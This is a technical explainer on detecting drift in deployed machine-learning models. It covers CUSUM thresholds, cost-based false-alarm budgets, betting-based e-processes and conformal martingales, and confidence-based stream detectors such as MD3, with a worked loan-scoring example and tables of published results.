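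$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + Y_t - X_t\hat\xi - \Delta/2).$$

Here $Y_t$ is the score, $X_t\hat\xi$ is the value the model predicts from known factors such as the hour, and $\Delta$ is the shift to detect. Estimating the cycle adds error to the baseline, and their adjustment for small calibration sets also accounts for this error. In their regression simulation, the adjustment worked about as well as it did for a simple mean.

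Daily means also remove a daily cycle but not a weekly one. Neither remedy helps with a cycle longer than the calibration set. If the owner calibrates in spring and the inputs change every December, the first December will look like drift.

**Skewed scores.** For confidences that cluster near 1, the table uses an exponential distribution for the gap between confidence and 1, which gives a long tail of low confidences. A chart for falling confidence adds up these low values, so false alarms become about ten times as frequent as planned. Raising the threshold from 20.3 to 26.4 brings false alarms back to the planned rate but adds about 25 inputs to the detection delay.

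A chart for rising confidence would instead have hardly any false alarms and a needlessly high threshold. Skewness can therefore raise or lower the ARL. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* found that a conventional CUSUM had a much larger ARL than intended on right-skewed data, while CUSUMs with resampled limits performed reasonably well. In Gandy and Kvaløy's tests on exponential data, charts that assumed a normal distribution did not meet their guarantee, but charts that resampled the observations did well, especially with a calibration set of 500.

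### Limits that follow the inputs

The noise in a chart sometimes depends on which inputs arrive. Franck and colleagues monitor whether a model's probabilities stay calibrated, using a CUSUM that compares each probability with the actual outcome. Outcomes vary much more by chance when the predicted probability is 0.5 than when it is 0.99, so a fixed limit would allow more false alarms at some times than at others.

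They therefore calculate a new limit at every step. Assuming the model's current probabilities are correct, they simulate 5,000 outcomes and use them to update 5,000 simulated sums. The limit is the value that a share $\alpha$ of these sums exceed. The next step starts only from sums below the limit, so the calculation includes only streams without an earlier alarm, as in Cobb and colleagues' method. In simulations with a target ARL of 200, average run lengths ranged from 205 to 234. When the probabilities were wrong, the average time to an alarm was between 14 and 43 steps.

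Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, use dynamic limits for clinical models whose predictions can influence treatment. They set a total false alarm probability for a fixed monitoring period and schedule how much of it the monitor may use by each date. They simulate outcomes for the patients who arrived, so the limits adapt to changes in the mix of patients. The limits also allow for error in the estimated baseline. In one test, they used 200 patients as the baseline for a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, and set the total false alarm probability at 20%. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. They suggest that changes in anti-nausea treatment and the COVID-19 pandemic may explain the alarm.

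Both methods need outcomes, so they can't give an early warning when outcomes arrive months later. A monitor that has only scores can still adjust its threshold to known conditions, such as the number of inputs. The lender's alarm threshold of 0.892 is three standard errors below the baseline on a day with 400 applications. On a day with 100, the standard error doubles to 0.012, so the threshold should be 0.874.

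### Setting the budget from costs

The budget itself can come from the cost of a false alarm and the cost of delay. Let $c_F$ be the cost of investigating a false alarm and $c_D$ the cost of each input that the model handles between a real change and the alarm. With $n$ inputs and $r$ real changes a year, the yearly cost at an ARL of $A$ is roughly

$$c_F\,\frac{n}{A} + c_D\,r\,\frac{\log A}{D},$$

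where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The cost is lowest at

$$A^* = \frac{c_F}{c_D}\cdot D\cdot\frac{n}{r}.$$

Suppose a false alarm costs the service \$1,000, each input during the delay costs \$2, and real changes occur twice a year, each shifting the scores by a tenth of a standard deviation. Then $A^* = 500 \times 0.005 \times 182{,}500 \approx 456{,}000$, or one false alarm every 15 months.

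| Budget | False alarms per year | Delay per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | \$12,000 | \$8,300 | \$20,300 |
| One a year | \$1,000 | \$10,200 | \$11,200 |
| One in ten years | \$100 | \$12,100 | \$12,200 |

In this example, a budget that is too strict does much less harm than one that is too loose, because raising the ARL adds little delay. For shifts of half a standard deviation, the best ARL would be 31 years, although no one could confirm such a low false alarm rate with an ordinary calibration set.

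The calculation treats every false alarm as equally harmful. Singh warns of alarm fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore alarms or turn them off. Frequent false alarms then slow the response to real changes, which is another reason to choose a stricter budget.

An owner who cares most about the share of alarms that are false can limit that share instead. Xie and colleagues describe Albert Shiryaev's method, which assumes that a change has the same small probability $\rho$ of starting at each input. The monitor updates the probability that a change has already happened and raises an alarm when that probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, at most 10% of alarms are false if the assumptions hold. With two changes a year, the 90% threshold is nearly the same as a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of $9/\rho \approx 1.6$ million, which would take about 115 inputs to detect a shift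 of half a standard deviation. The owner must estimate $\rho$, but an error in the estimate has little effect on the delay. If changes were ten times rarer, the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold would be ten times higher and the delay only about 18 inputs longer.

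## Can false alarms be limited without knowing how the scores are distributed?

The thresholds in the previous section depend on how the scores are distributed. Other methods set the threshold by simple arithmetic instead. In these methods, an imaginary gambler bets on each new score at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. If the gambler gets rich, the odds were probably unfair, so the monitor raises an alarm.

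*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) calls this "testing by betting". A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets all of it on each score. Before a score arrives, the gambler chooses a payoff for every value it could take. The payoffs can't be negative, and their expected value must be 1 if nothing has changed. When the score arrives, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the payoff for that value. This wealth is a test martingale. Its expected value stays at 1 on an unchanged stream, and no rule for when to stop can raise it above 1.

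Ville's inequality turns this into an alarm threshold:

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. If more than 1% of unchanged streams reached that wealth, those streams alone would raise the expected wealth above 1. An alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has a lifetime false alarm probability of at most 1%, even if the user checks after every input.

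The likelihood ratio that CUSUM uses is one such payoff, and it makes wealth grow fastest when the user knows the distributions before and after the change. Betting also works when the user knows neither distribution, as long as some payoff is fair when there has been no change.

### Bets on entropy

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, bet on a classifier's entropy. They replace each entropy with its quantile $u$, the share of baseline entropies that are no higher. If nothing has changed, the quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the entropies (provided it is continuous). Their mean is 0.5, so this payoff has an expected value of 1:

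$$b(u) = 1 + \varepsilon\,(u - 0.5), \qquad -2 \le \varepsilon \le 2.$$

A positive $\varepsilon$ is a bet that entropy has risen, and a negative one is a bet that it has fallen. Suppose the gambler keeps $\varepsilon = 1$ for six loan applications:

| Application | Quantile $u$ | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 2.07 |
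| 5 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 2.69 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 2.96 |

A wealth of 2.96 is weak evidence, because up to a third of unchanged streams could reach it at some point. If the wealth kept growing at the same average rate, it would pass 100 at the 26th application.

When nothing has changed, betting this heavily usually loses most of the gambler's wealth. The expected wealth stays at 1 only because a few lucky streams produce enormous gains. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the typical gambler has about 0.01 left after 100 unchanged inputs and about $10^{-20}$ after 1,000, far too little to recover quickly when a change comes. Bar and colleagues therefore start with $\varepsilon = 0$ and adjust it after each input towards the bet that would have paid better. The adjustment may use only past scores, because a gambler who saw the next score before betting would always win.

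If the entropies were normally distributed and rose by half a standard deviation, the best constant bet would be $\varepsilon \approx 1.45$, and reaching 100 would take about 45 inputs. A likelihood ratio based on the exact distributions would take about 37. The gambler doesn't know the best bet in advance, so real delays are longer.

Bar and colleagues tried the test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a quarter of the validation images to estimate the baseline. On other unaltered images, the wealth stayed below 1. On images with the mildest of five levels of brightness corruption, it rose as high as $10^{200}$. The test clearly reacts to small changes, but they plotted too few runs to establish a false alarm rate.

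The researchers mainly wanted to adapt the network until its entropies matched the baseline again. With this adaptation, the wealth levelled off. A vision transformer's accuracy on the most severe corruptions rose from 52% to 67%. But if the wealth is also used as an alarm, it may miss remaining errors, because the adaptation removes the difference that the alarm measures even where the answers are still wrong. The researchers also warn that a new class mix could set off the test and cause unnecessary adaptation.

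Like a CUSUM for the mean, this payoff misses a change that pushes entropies towards both extremes. A payoff of $0.5 + 6(u-0.5)^2$ would suit that change better, because it equals about 1.7 for quantiles of 0.05 and 0.95 but only 0.5 for a quantile of 0.5. It is also fair on unchanged data.

### When the baseline is only an estimate

The guarantee assumes that the quantiles come from the true baseline. The tutorial *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) mostly treats the distribution before the change as known, because users usually have plenty of earlier data. But if a monitor runs indefinitely, even a small error in the baseline eventually matters.

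With a calibration set of $n$ scores, the mean quantile of unchanged data typically differs from 0.5 by about $0.29/\sqrt{n}$. A gambler who finds the best bet against that error gains about $1/(2n)$ in log wealth per input, so the gambler's wealth reaches 100 after roughly $9n$ inputs. If the lender calibrated on 1,000 applications, a false alarm could come after about 9,200 more, or 23 days, even though the 1% limit was supposed to hold forever.

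The ImageNet test was well within this range. Its baseline came from 12,500 images, so an error of this size would have taken about 115,000 images to produce an alarm, but only 37,500 were left for testing.

### Ranks instead of a baseline

The gambler can avoid estimating a baseline by betting on how each score ranks among all the scores so far. If the tenth entropy has rank 8 from the bottom, the method draws a random number between 0.7 and 0.8. In general, a score with rank $R_t$ among the first $t$ becomes

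$$p_t = \frac{R_t - 1 + V_t}{t},$$

where $V_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. These values are conformal p-values, and the wealth from betting on them is a conformal test martingale. The calibration scores can serve as the first entries in the ranking.

The ranks are fair to bet on if the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Each $p_t$ is then uniform and independent of the earlier ones, so Ville's inequality applies without error from an estimated baseline. Independent scores from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, whatever that distribution is. Scores with a daily cycle or from applications that arrive in clusters are not.

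The gambler bets only on the ranks of the scores because, as Ramdas and colleagues explain, no bet on the raw data can be fair under every exchangeable distribution and still make money when exchangeability fails. Ranking solves this by discarding information. Another solution is to play many games in parallel, each against a different set of possible distributions, and count only the lowest wealth.

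A conformal martingale can react to any departure from exchangeability, including a benign one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on data from a US survey of medical expenditure. The model's prediction intervals should contain 90% of outcomes. The mix of inputs changed after 500 of 3,000 test cases, and the standard martingale raised an alarm even though the intervals then contained more of the outcomes than before.

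Their version first tries to adapt by estimating how much more common each kind of input has become and giving earlier cases of that kind more weight in the ranking. It raised no alarm on the survey data. On small photographs with increasing brightness corruption, it raised an alarm only at the most severe level, while the standard martingale raised one at the mildest.

This main martingale ranks the model's errors, so it needs the correct answers. A second martingale needs only the inputs. If the main one raises an alarm and the second doesn't, Prinster and colleagues diagnose concept drift. A user without the correct answers would have only the second martingale, which would miss that drift.

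Earlier versions of the paper left out a condition from the theory behind the weighted version. Each new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. Without this condition, each p-value can be uniform on its own and still depend on the previous ones, which breaks the guarantee. The researchers state that the condition holds in the setting they tested, so the correction does not affect their experimental results. The guarantee also assumes that the estimated weights are correct.

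### Bets on bounded scores

For scores with fixed limits, such as confidence, the gambler can bet on the mean directly. The lender's baseline mean is 0.91, so a bet on a fall could pay

$$e_t = 1 + \lambda_t\,(0.91 - x_t), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_t \le 11.1.$$

The upper limit keeps the payoff from turning negative at a confidence of 1. With $\lambda = 3$, a confidence of 0.65 pays 1.78 and one of 0.99 pays 0.76. The expected payoff is 1 if the mean confidence is 0.91 and lower if the mean is higher. The expected wealth is therefore at most 1 at any stopping time, for every distribution with a mean of at least 0.91. A process with this property is an e-process, and Ville's inequality limits its false alarms too.

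If the mean falls to 0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.12, the best $\lambda$ is about 1.35, and the wealth reaches 100 after roughly 340 applications, which takes less than a day. A gambler can bet more after seeing that past scores vary little, whereas ADWIN's simpler rule can't use that information.

The scores don't have to be independent or identically distributed, but the expected value of each score, given all the earlier ones, must be at least 0.91. If confidence is always lower at night, or if one low score makes the next more likely to be low, the gambler can profit even without any lasting change.

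*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared an e-process of this kind with more familiar tests. The scores were grades from a language model that judges other systems' answers. After every fifth item in a stream of 1,200, the judge also graded one of 200 answers that people had already graded, and the monitors tracked the gap between its grade and the human one. In some streams, a different version of the judge that gave slightly higher grades took over after item 300. Li ran 60 streams for each condition, on two collections of graded answers, HelpSteer2 and TL;DR.

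The rolling z-test compared recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% level after every new observation. Li describes this as the usual practice in industry. The first figure in each table cell is for HelpSteer2 and the second is for TL;DR.

| Method | Unchanged streams with a false alarm | New judge detected | Median delay (items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 130, 168 |
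| Page-Hinkley, calibrated | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 555, 550 |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 498, 555 |

The z-test was the fastest, but it raised alarms on most streams whether or not the judge had changed. When the judge did change, the z-test raised an alarm too early in 16 of 60 streams on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR. The e-process was set to allow a false alarm rate of at most 10%, and its observed rate was about 3%. That is only two false alarms in 60 streams, so the true rate is uncertain. Li set the Page-Hinkley threshold using 60 additional unchanged streams, which the e-process didn't need.

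The comparison also gave the e-process an exact baseline. Li drew the regraded answers at random from a fixed set and had stored the original judge's grades for all of them, so the mean gap before the change was known without error. A stream of new inputs has no such baseline. Li used a second monitor that had to estimate its baseline, and tested only for falls of more than 0.05 to allow for errors in the estimate.

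The lender could do the same by betting that the mean is below 0.90 instead of 0.91. With 1,000 calibration scores, the estimated mean has a standard error of 0.004, so the margin of 0.01 covers most estimation errors. But detecting a fall to 0.89 would then take about 1,300 applications instead of 340.

### A new gambler for every input

A single gambler can lose a lot of wealth before the change occurs. If only 0.001 is left by then, the wealth must grow 100,000-fold to reach 100, which takes two and a half times as long as growing from 1 to 100.

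Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every input. In terms of the game, a new gambler joins each time with a wealth of 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the gamblers' total wealth reaches $A$. If they all make the same bets, the total follows a simple recursion:

$$M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic with a betting payoff in place of the likelihood ratio. A gambler with a fresh stake is always present when the change happens, however badly earlier gamblers did. For the six applications in the entropy example, the total reaches 11.4 from stakes of 6.

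The guarantee on the ARL has a short proof. If nothing changes, each gambler's expected wealth is at most the 1 they brought. The expected total at the alarm is therefore at most the expected number of gamblers by then, which equals the expected number of inputs. But the total at the alarm is at least $A$, so the expected number of inputs, which is the ARL, is also at least $A$.

By the same argument, the sum doesn't limit the lifetime false alarm probability. The total stake grows by 1 with every input, so the sum would reach $A$ after $A$ inputs even if nobody placed a bet.

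Shin and colleagues also describe a version like CUSUM that uses only the richest gambler's wealth instead of the sum. With the same threshold, this version never raises an alarm before the sum does, so they recommend the sum when the user can't calculate a tighter threshold.

They tried their method on the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games. They assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the team's average margin was at most −1 before any improvement. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the method raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The method needed no calibration set because the researchers chose the −1 themselves. A model's owner could similarly set a minimum acceptable mean confidence.

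When the user can't specify any baseline distribution, Saha and Ramdas calculate such a sum for every possible one and use the smallest. Their alarm goes off only if no fixed distribution fits the whole stream.

Prinster and colleagues measured how much the fresh stakes help. They simulated concept drift in three data sets, 200 times each, and compared their martingales with tests that track how often outcomes fall outside the prediction intervals. All four methods need outcomes. The table gives the average delays, measured in number of observations.

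| Data | Single martingale, lifetime 1% | Interval-error test, lifetime 1% | Martingale with fresh stakes, ARL 20,000 | Interval-error detector, ARL 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Fresh stakes cut the martingale's delay by 12% to 18%, although part of the gain came from the weaker guarantee. The single martingale was more than three times as fast as the interval-error test with the same lifetime limit. With an average run length (ARL) guarantee, the martingale's advantage was much smaller, and it disappeared on the bike-sharing data.

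To limit the lifetime probability of a false alarm while still starting new bets, a monitor must keep the sum of the gamblers' stakes to at most 1. Farran's monitor, PITMonitor, gives the gambler who joins at input $t$ a stake of $1/(t(t+1))$. The first gets a half, the second a sixth, and the one who joins at input 2,501 about one six-millionth. For a 5% limit, that gambler must multiply their stake by about 125 million to set off the alarm alone.

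PITMonitor tests whether a model's probabilities have become more or less reliable, so it needs to observe outcomes. It records where each outcome falls in the model's predicted distribution, ranks that position against earlier ones, and bets that new ranks will fall where past ranks fell most often. The same betting method would work on ranked entropies.

Farran tested PITMonitor on the same simulated streams as the detectors from river, with three kinds of change. PITMonitor detected the change in every stream without an earlier false alarm, but often slowly. The average delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change, 189 for one that phased in over 500 observations, and 1,919 for one that began in small regions of the input space and expanded in three steps. ADWIN's delays for the same changes were 27, 27 and 115 observations, and it had fewer false alarms. PITMonitor's advantage is that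 its limit on false alarms holds for streams of any length, but these streams had only 2,500 normal observations, too few for that to matter much.

### What a long history costs

Fresh stakes don't help if the bets themselves depend on an average over the whole history. Suppose a monitor tracks the share of low-confidence inputs, which has been 5% for 100,000 inputs and then rises to 10%. After $n$ more inputs, the running mean has risen by

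$$0.05 \cdot \frac{n}{100{,}000 + n}.$$

$n$ must be 25,000 for a rise of 0.01. By then the monitor has received 1,250 more low-confidence inputs than it would have without the change, and the mean has risen only from 5% to 6%. After 1,000 stable inputs, the same rise would take only 250 more.

PITMonitor has this problem because its bets depend on a histogram of all past ranks. After 100,000 stable observations, it would take about 25,000 new ones to make up a fifth of the histogram. Until then, the bets mostly follow the old pattern, which is nearly flat, and win little. The ranks also become less informative as new scores join the comparison set, because later scores like them look ordinary again. Farran warns that after a long stable period, the signal may fade before the wealth reaches the threshold, and suggests resetting the histogram periodically.

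If the monitor in the example restarted its average every 10,000 inputs, a rise of 0.01 would take at most 2,500 inputs, unless a restart interrupted it. Restarting also saves memory in a monitor that ranks each score against all earlier ones, because it has to store those scores.

If a monitor discards all old scores when it restarts, any earlier change becomes part of the new baseline, much as in ADWIN. If it instead starts each new ranking with the original calibration set, it signals a lasting change again after every restart.

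Restarts also add to the total chance of a false alarm, so a user who wants a lifetime limit of 5% has to divide it among the runs. If each run gets half of what remains, the wealth in the tenth run has to reach about 20,000 instead of 20 to raise an alarm, and detection takes roughly three times as long. A user who can accept an occasional false alarm would do better to keep the threshold fixed and settle for a guaranteed ARL.

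## How do stream detectors based on classifier margins and confidence work?

Control charts, window tests and betting methods work on any stream of numbers. Data-stream researchers have also designed detectors around a classifier's uncertainty. Most of these detectors retrain the classifier after an alarm, so researchers usually judge them by how accurate the classifier stays. The table lists the main ones in order of publication.

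| Method | Score | Aggregate | Alarm rule | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on margins (2009) | Class probability or distance from the class boundary | Two windows | Two-sample test | None for the alarm |
| A-distance (2010) | Margin | Histogram of a window | Large difference from a reference histogram | None for the alarm |
| CDBD (2013) | Confidence | Histogram of a batch | Large Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference batch | For selected inputs |
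| MD3 (2017) | Whether the input is uncertain | EWMA | Too many standard deviations from the baseline | After an alarm |
| Uncertainty Drift Detection (2021) | Entropy | ADWIN's window | Two parts of the window have different means | After an alarm |
| PUDD (2024) | Probability given to the wrong classes | Histograms on both sides of each possible split | Chi-square test | For every input |

### Early detectors

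*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) reviews the early work. In 2009, Dries and Rückert suggested running two-sample tests, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, on the probabilities that a classifier assigns. They also monitored average uncertainty with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and is least certain about inputs close to it. In 2010, Dredze, Oates and Piatko detected when a text classifier started receiving text from a new domain by comparing histograms of its margins using the A-distance. In its general form, the A-distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same range of values.

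Confidence Distribution Batch Detection (CDBD), which Lindstrom, Mac Namee and Delany published in 2013, compares histograms of classifier confidence using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They combined it with active learning, in which people label only selected inputs, to reduce the labelling needed to keep a text classifier up to date.

Suppose that 10% of the lender's baseline confidences lie below 0.7, 25% between 0.7 and 0.9, and 65% above 0.9. In a recent batch, the shares are 15%, 30% and 55%. The largest gap is 0.10, so the A-distance over these ranges is 0.20. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

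$$0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.10} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.25} + 0.55\ln\frac{0.55}{0.65} \approx 0.024.$$

Whether a divergence of 0.024 is large depends on the batch size. If nothing has changed, about 39% of batches of 40 applications would diverge at least this much by chance, but fewer than one in 10,000 batches of 400 would.

Sethi and Kantardzic object that these detectors react to any change in the distribution of scores. If many confidences rise from 0.95 to 0.99, the histogram changes, but the model's answers probably stay the same. Their method, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), therefore counts only the inputs near the classifier's decision boundary.

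### How MD3 works

MD3 follows four steps:

1. Set $S_t = 1$ if input $t$ falls in the classifier's uncertain region, and $S_t = 0$ otherwise. For an SVM, the region is the strip $|w \cdot x + b| \le 1$ along the boundary. For a two-class model with probabilities, it contains the inputs whose class probabilities differ by at most 0.5, which means a confidence of 0.75 or less.
2. Update a moving average, the margin density:
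$$MD_t = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)MD_{t-1} + \frac{1}{N}S_t.$$
This is an EWMA with $\lambda = 1/N$.
3. Suspect drift if the margin density has moved too far in either direction:
$$|MD_t - MD_{\text{ref}}| > \theta\,\sigma_{\text{ref}}.$$
4. Ask for the correct answers to the next $N$ inputs. If accuracy has dropped by more than $\theta$ of its own reference standard deviations, retrain on these inputs and calculate new reference values from them. Otherwise, discard the labels and keep the model.

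MD3 computes its reference values by cross-validation on the training data. It splits the data into five parts, trains on four, measures margin density and accuracy on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The reference values are the mean and standard deviation of each measure across the five results.

Suppose the reference density is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, $\theta = 2$ and $N = 500$. The density can then move between 0.16 and 0.24 without an alarm. If the share of uncertain inputs jumps to 0.30, the moving average crosses the upper limit after about 255 inputs. If it jumps to 0.25, the crossing takes about 805 inputs. MD3 then waits for the correct answers for 500 inputs before it retrains, so the lender would still wait months for its borrowers' outcomes.

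MD3 also works with classifiers that give no probabilities, such as single decision trees. Sethi and Kantardzic train 20 trees, each on a random half of the features, and treat an input as uncertain when the trees disagree enough. An SVM similarly spreads its weight over many features. If only some of those features change, the changed and unchanged features point to different classes, which pushes the input into the uncertain region. A logistic regression that used as few features as possible lacked this redundancy, and MD3 with that model raised no alarm on a stream of phishing websites that other versions of MD3 handled well.

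A limit of two reference standard deviations doesn't guarantee a particular false alarm rate. For example, Adult, one of the test data sets, has about 7,300 training records, or 1,465 in each of the five parts, and uses $N = 2{,}500$. If the inputs are independent, the moving average varies less than the averages of the five parts, so the limit is about 3.7 of the moving average's own standard deviations and the ARL is roughly 850,000 inputs. But a standard deviation calculated from five values is at least 35% too small about one time in five, which reduces the ARL to 26,000 or less.

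### When margin density misses the error

Sethi and Kantardzic first tried the measure on artificial data with two features and two classes. They trained an SVM and a pair of decision trees on 500 points, then tested them on 500 points from a changed distribution. For comparison, they calculated the Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between histograms of the raw features and here runs from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each quantity changed.

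| Change in the data | Error, SVM | Margin density, SVM | Error, trees | Margin density, trees | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature shifts across the boundary | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Shift away from the boundary | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Equal shift towards the boundary | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Both features shift drastically | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
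| An irrelevant third feature shifts | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Tightly packed classes shift | 0.41 | −0.72 | 0.41 | −0.19 | 0.82 |

Margin density correctly did not respond to the shift away from the boundary or the change in the irrelevant feature. The Hellinger distance was the same for equal shifts away from the boundary and towards it, although only the shift towards it increased the error. For the tightly packed classes, margin density fell as the error rose, so MD3 also needs a lower limit on margin density.

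MD3 fails badly on the drastic shift in both features. The error rose by 0.50, but the margin density barely changed for the SVM and didn't change at all for the trees. The shifted points were probably far inside the wrong class's region, where both features indicated the same wrong class. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such changes rare and leave them to detectors designed for novel data. However, a data pipeline fault could plausibly affect every feature at once, and MD3 would then give no warning of a very large loss of accuracy.

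The size of the change in margin density is also a poor predictor of how much the error increases. For the SVM, the density rose by 0.43 when the error rose by 0.19, and by 0.42 when the error rose by only 0.05. The method therefore needs the check on labelled data before retraining.

In another artificial test, the data had 20 features, of which the first five were irrelevant to the class. Sethi and Kantardzic changed more and more features, starting with the irrelevant ones, and recorded when each measure first responded. The Hellinger distance responded when the first feature changed, average uncertainty at the sixth, margin density at the 11th and the error at the 12th. They consider margin density's later response an advantage. But a user who wants to act before accuracy falls might prefer average uncertainty, which responded as soon as the first relevant feature changed.

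### MD3 on altered data and security streams

The next experiments used six public data sets, including handwritten digits, wines and bank customers. Sethi and Kantardzic shuffled each set and introduced one change halfway through by swapping values among a quarter of the features for one class. Accuracy fell sharply when they chose the most informative features, for example from 85% to 59% on the Adult data, but hardly changed when they chose the least informative ones.

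The experiments compared MD3 with two other detectors. One receives every true label and tracks the classifier's errors with an EWMA. The other, HDDDM, ignores the classifier and alarms when the Hellinger distance between recent and reference features grows too large. All the detectors caught all six harmful changes. The fully labelled tracker raised no false alarms, the SVM and tree versions of MD3 each raised one, and HDDDM raised six. On the six harmless changes, MD3 raised no alarms and HDDDM raised 12. Many of those 12 were benign alarms triggered by a real change in the features.

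HDDDM raised extra alarms but kept the classifier about as accurate as MD3 did. Average accuracy over the stream was about 92% with either detector, 93% with the fully labelled tracker and 77% without retraining. MD3's advantage on these data was that it wasted fewer labels.

The researchers then tested four security streams whose drifts they had not created. Two involved detecting spam, one phishing websites and one network intrusions. The first five columns of numbers give accuracy, and the last two give the share of the stream that needed labels. MD3 needed labels for the same share with an SVM as with trees.

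| Stream | No retraining | Fully labelled | MD3, SVM | MD3, trees | HDDDM | Labels, MD3 | Labels, HDDDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5% | 90.6% | 87.3% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| SpamAssassin | 67.0% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 12.6% | 21.9% |
| Phishing | 86.9% | 92.9% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 5.3% | 21.3% |
| Intrusions | 79.6% | 90.1% | 89.4% | 89.9% | 87.2% | 7.9% | 15.8% |

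MD3 stayed within a few points of the fully labelled tracker's accuracy on every stream and used far fewer labels. It was much more accurate than HDDDM on the first spam stream, where HDDDM raised its alarm late.

Sethi and Kantardzic report that MD3 reduced false alarms by 71% compared with HDDDM. That figure matches the totals for the four security streams, where each version of MD3 raised two false alarms and HDDDM raised seven. An alarm counted as false if the labelled check found no significant drop in accuracy, so the totals include alarms about harmless changes in the data. On the phishing stream, however, HDDDM and the fully labelled tracker each found two drifts that justified retraining, while MD3 found one and ended with lower accuracy.

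Two larger streams gave similar results. On electricity prices, MD3 needed half as many labels as HDDDM for about the same accuracy. On a stream of 218,515 forest records, the tree version signalled drift 22 times, compared with 16 for the fully labelled tracker. The tree version was also slightly more accurate (75.4% against 74.2%).

### Does a better uncertainty estimate help?

Uncertainty Drift Detection, which Baier and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the entropy of each prediction, whereas MD3 records only a yes or no for each input. It computes the entropy from the averaged predictions of Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a neural network many times with different neurons switched off at random. ADWIN monitors the entropies instead of errors, and an alarm triggers retraining on labelled data.

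Dropout is only one way to estimate a network's uncertainty. Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, tested whether the choice matters. They compared five methods:

- a single ordinary prediction
- Monte Carlo dropout with 100 runs
- an ensemble of three networks
- SWAG, which averages predictions over 100 sets of plausible network weights
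- ASH, which removes part of a late layer's activations before making a single prediction

Each method produced an entropy for ADWIN to monitor. Four of the seven real streams came from an insect trap, and the other three came from gas sensors, an electricity market and time-lapse photographs. Each network trained on the first 5% of its stream. After an alarm, it retrained on that 5% plus the most recent 1%. The researchers measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

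The methods differed very little. Averaged over the seven streams, the coefficient was 0.423 for the ordinary prediction, 0.422 for dropout, 0.417 for the ensemble, 0.426 for SWAG and 0.421 for ASH. SWAG's probabilities were much better calibrated on almost every stream, but this hardly helped it detect drift, probably because ADWIN compares entropies only with earlier ones from the same model. The ensemble took more than twice as long to run as the ordinary prediction.

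Winter and colleagues also checked whether the alarms came at useful times. They retrained the SWAG model as many times as its alarms had triggered retraining, but at evenly spaced or random points in the stream.

| Stream | No retraining | Retraining at alarms | Evenly spaced | Random | Retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | 0.299 | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.380 | 52 |
| Electricity | 0.191 | 0.419 | 0.346 | 0.351 | 7 |
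| Photographs | 0.520 | 0.540 | 0.555 | 0.557 | 52 |
| Insects, abrupt | 0.480 | 0.514 | 0.459 | 0.484 | 6 |
| Insects, incremental | 0.100 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.293 | 4 |
| Insects, incremental and abrupt | 0.299 | 0.445 | 0.483 | 0.443 | 25 |
| Insects, incremental and recurring | 0.160 | 0.302 | 0.344 | 0.320 | 21 |

Evenly spaced retraining did as well as or better than retraining at alarms on four of the seven streams. On average, it achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement that came from retraining at alarms. The alarms clearly helped on the gas and electricity streams and on the insect stream with abrupt changes. On the other streams, most of the benefit came from retraining itself. The evenly spaced schedule used the number of retrainings set by the detector, so a user without alarms would have to choose that number some other way.

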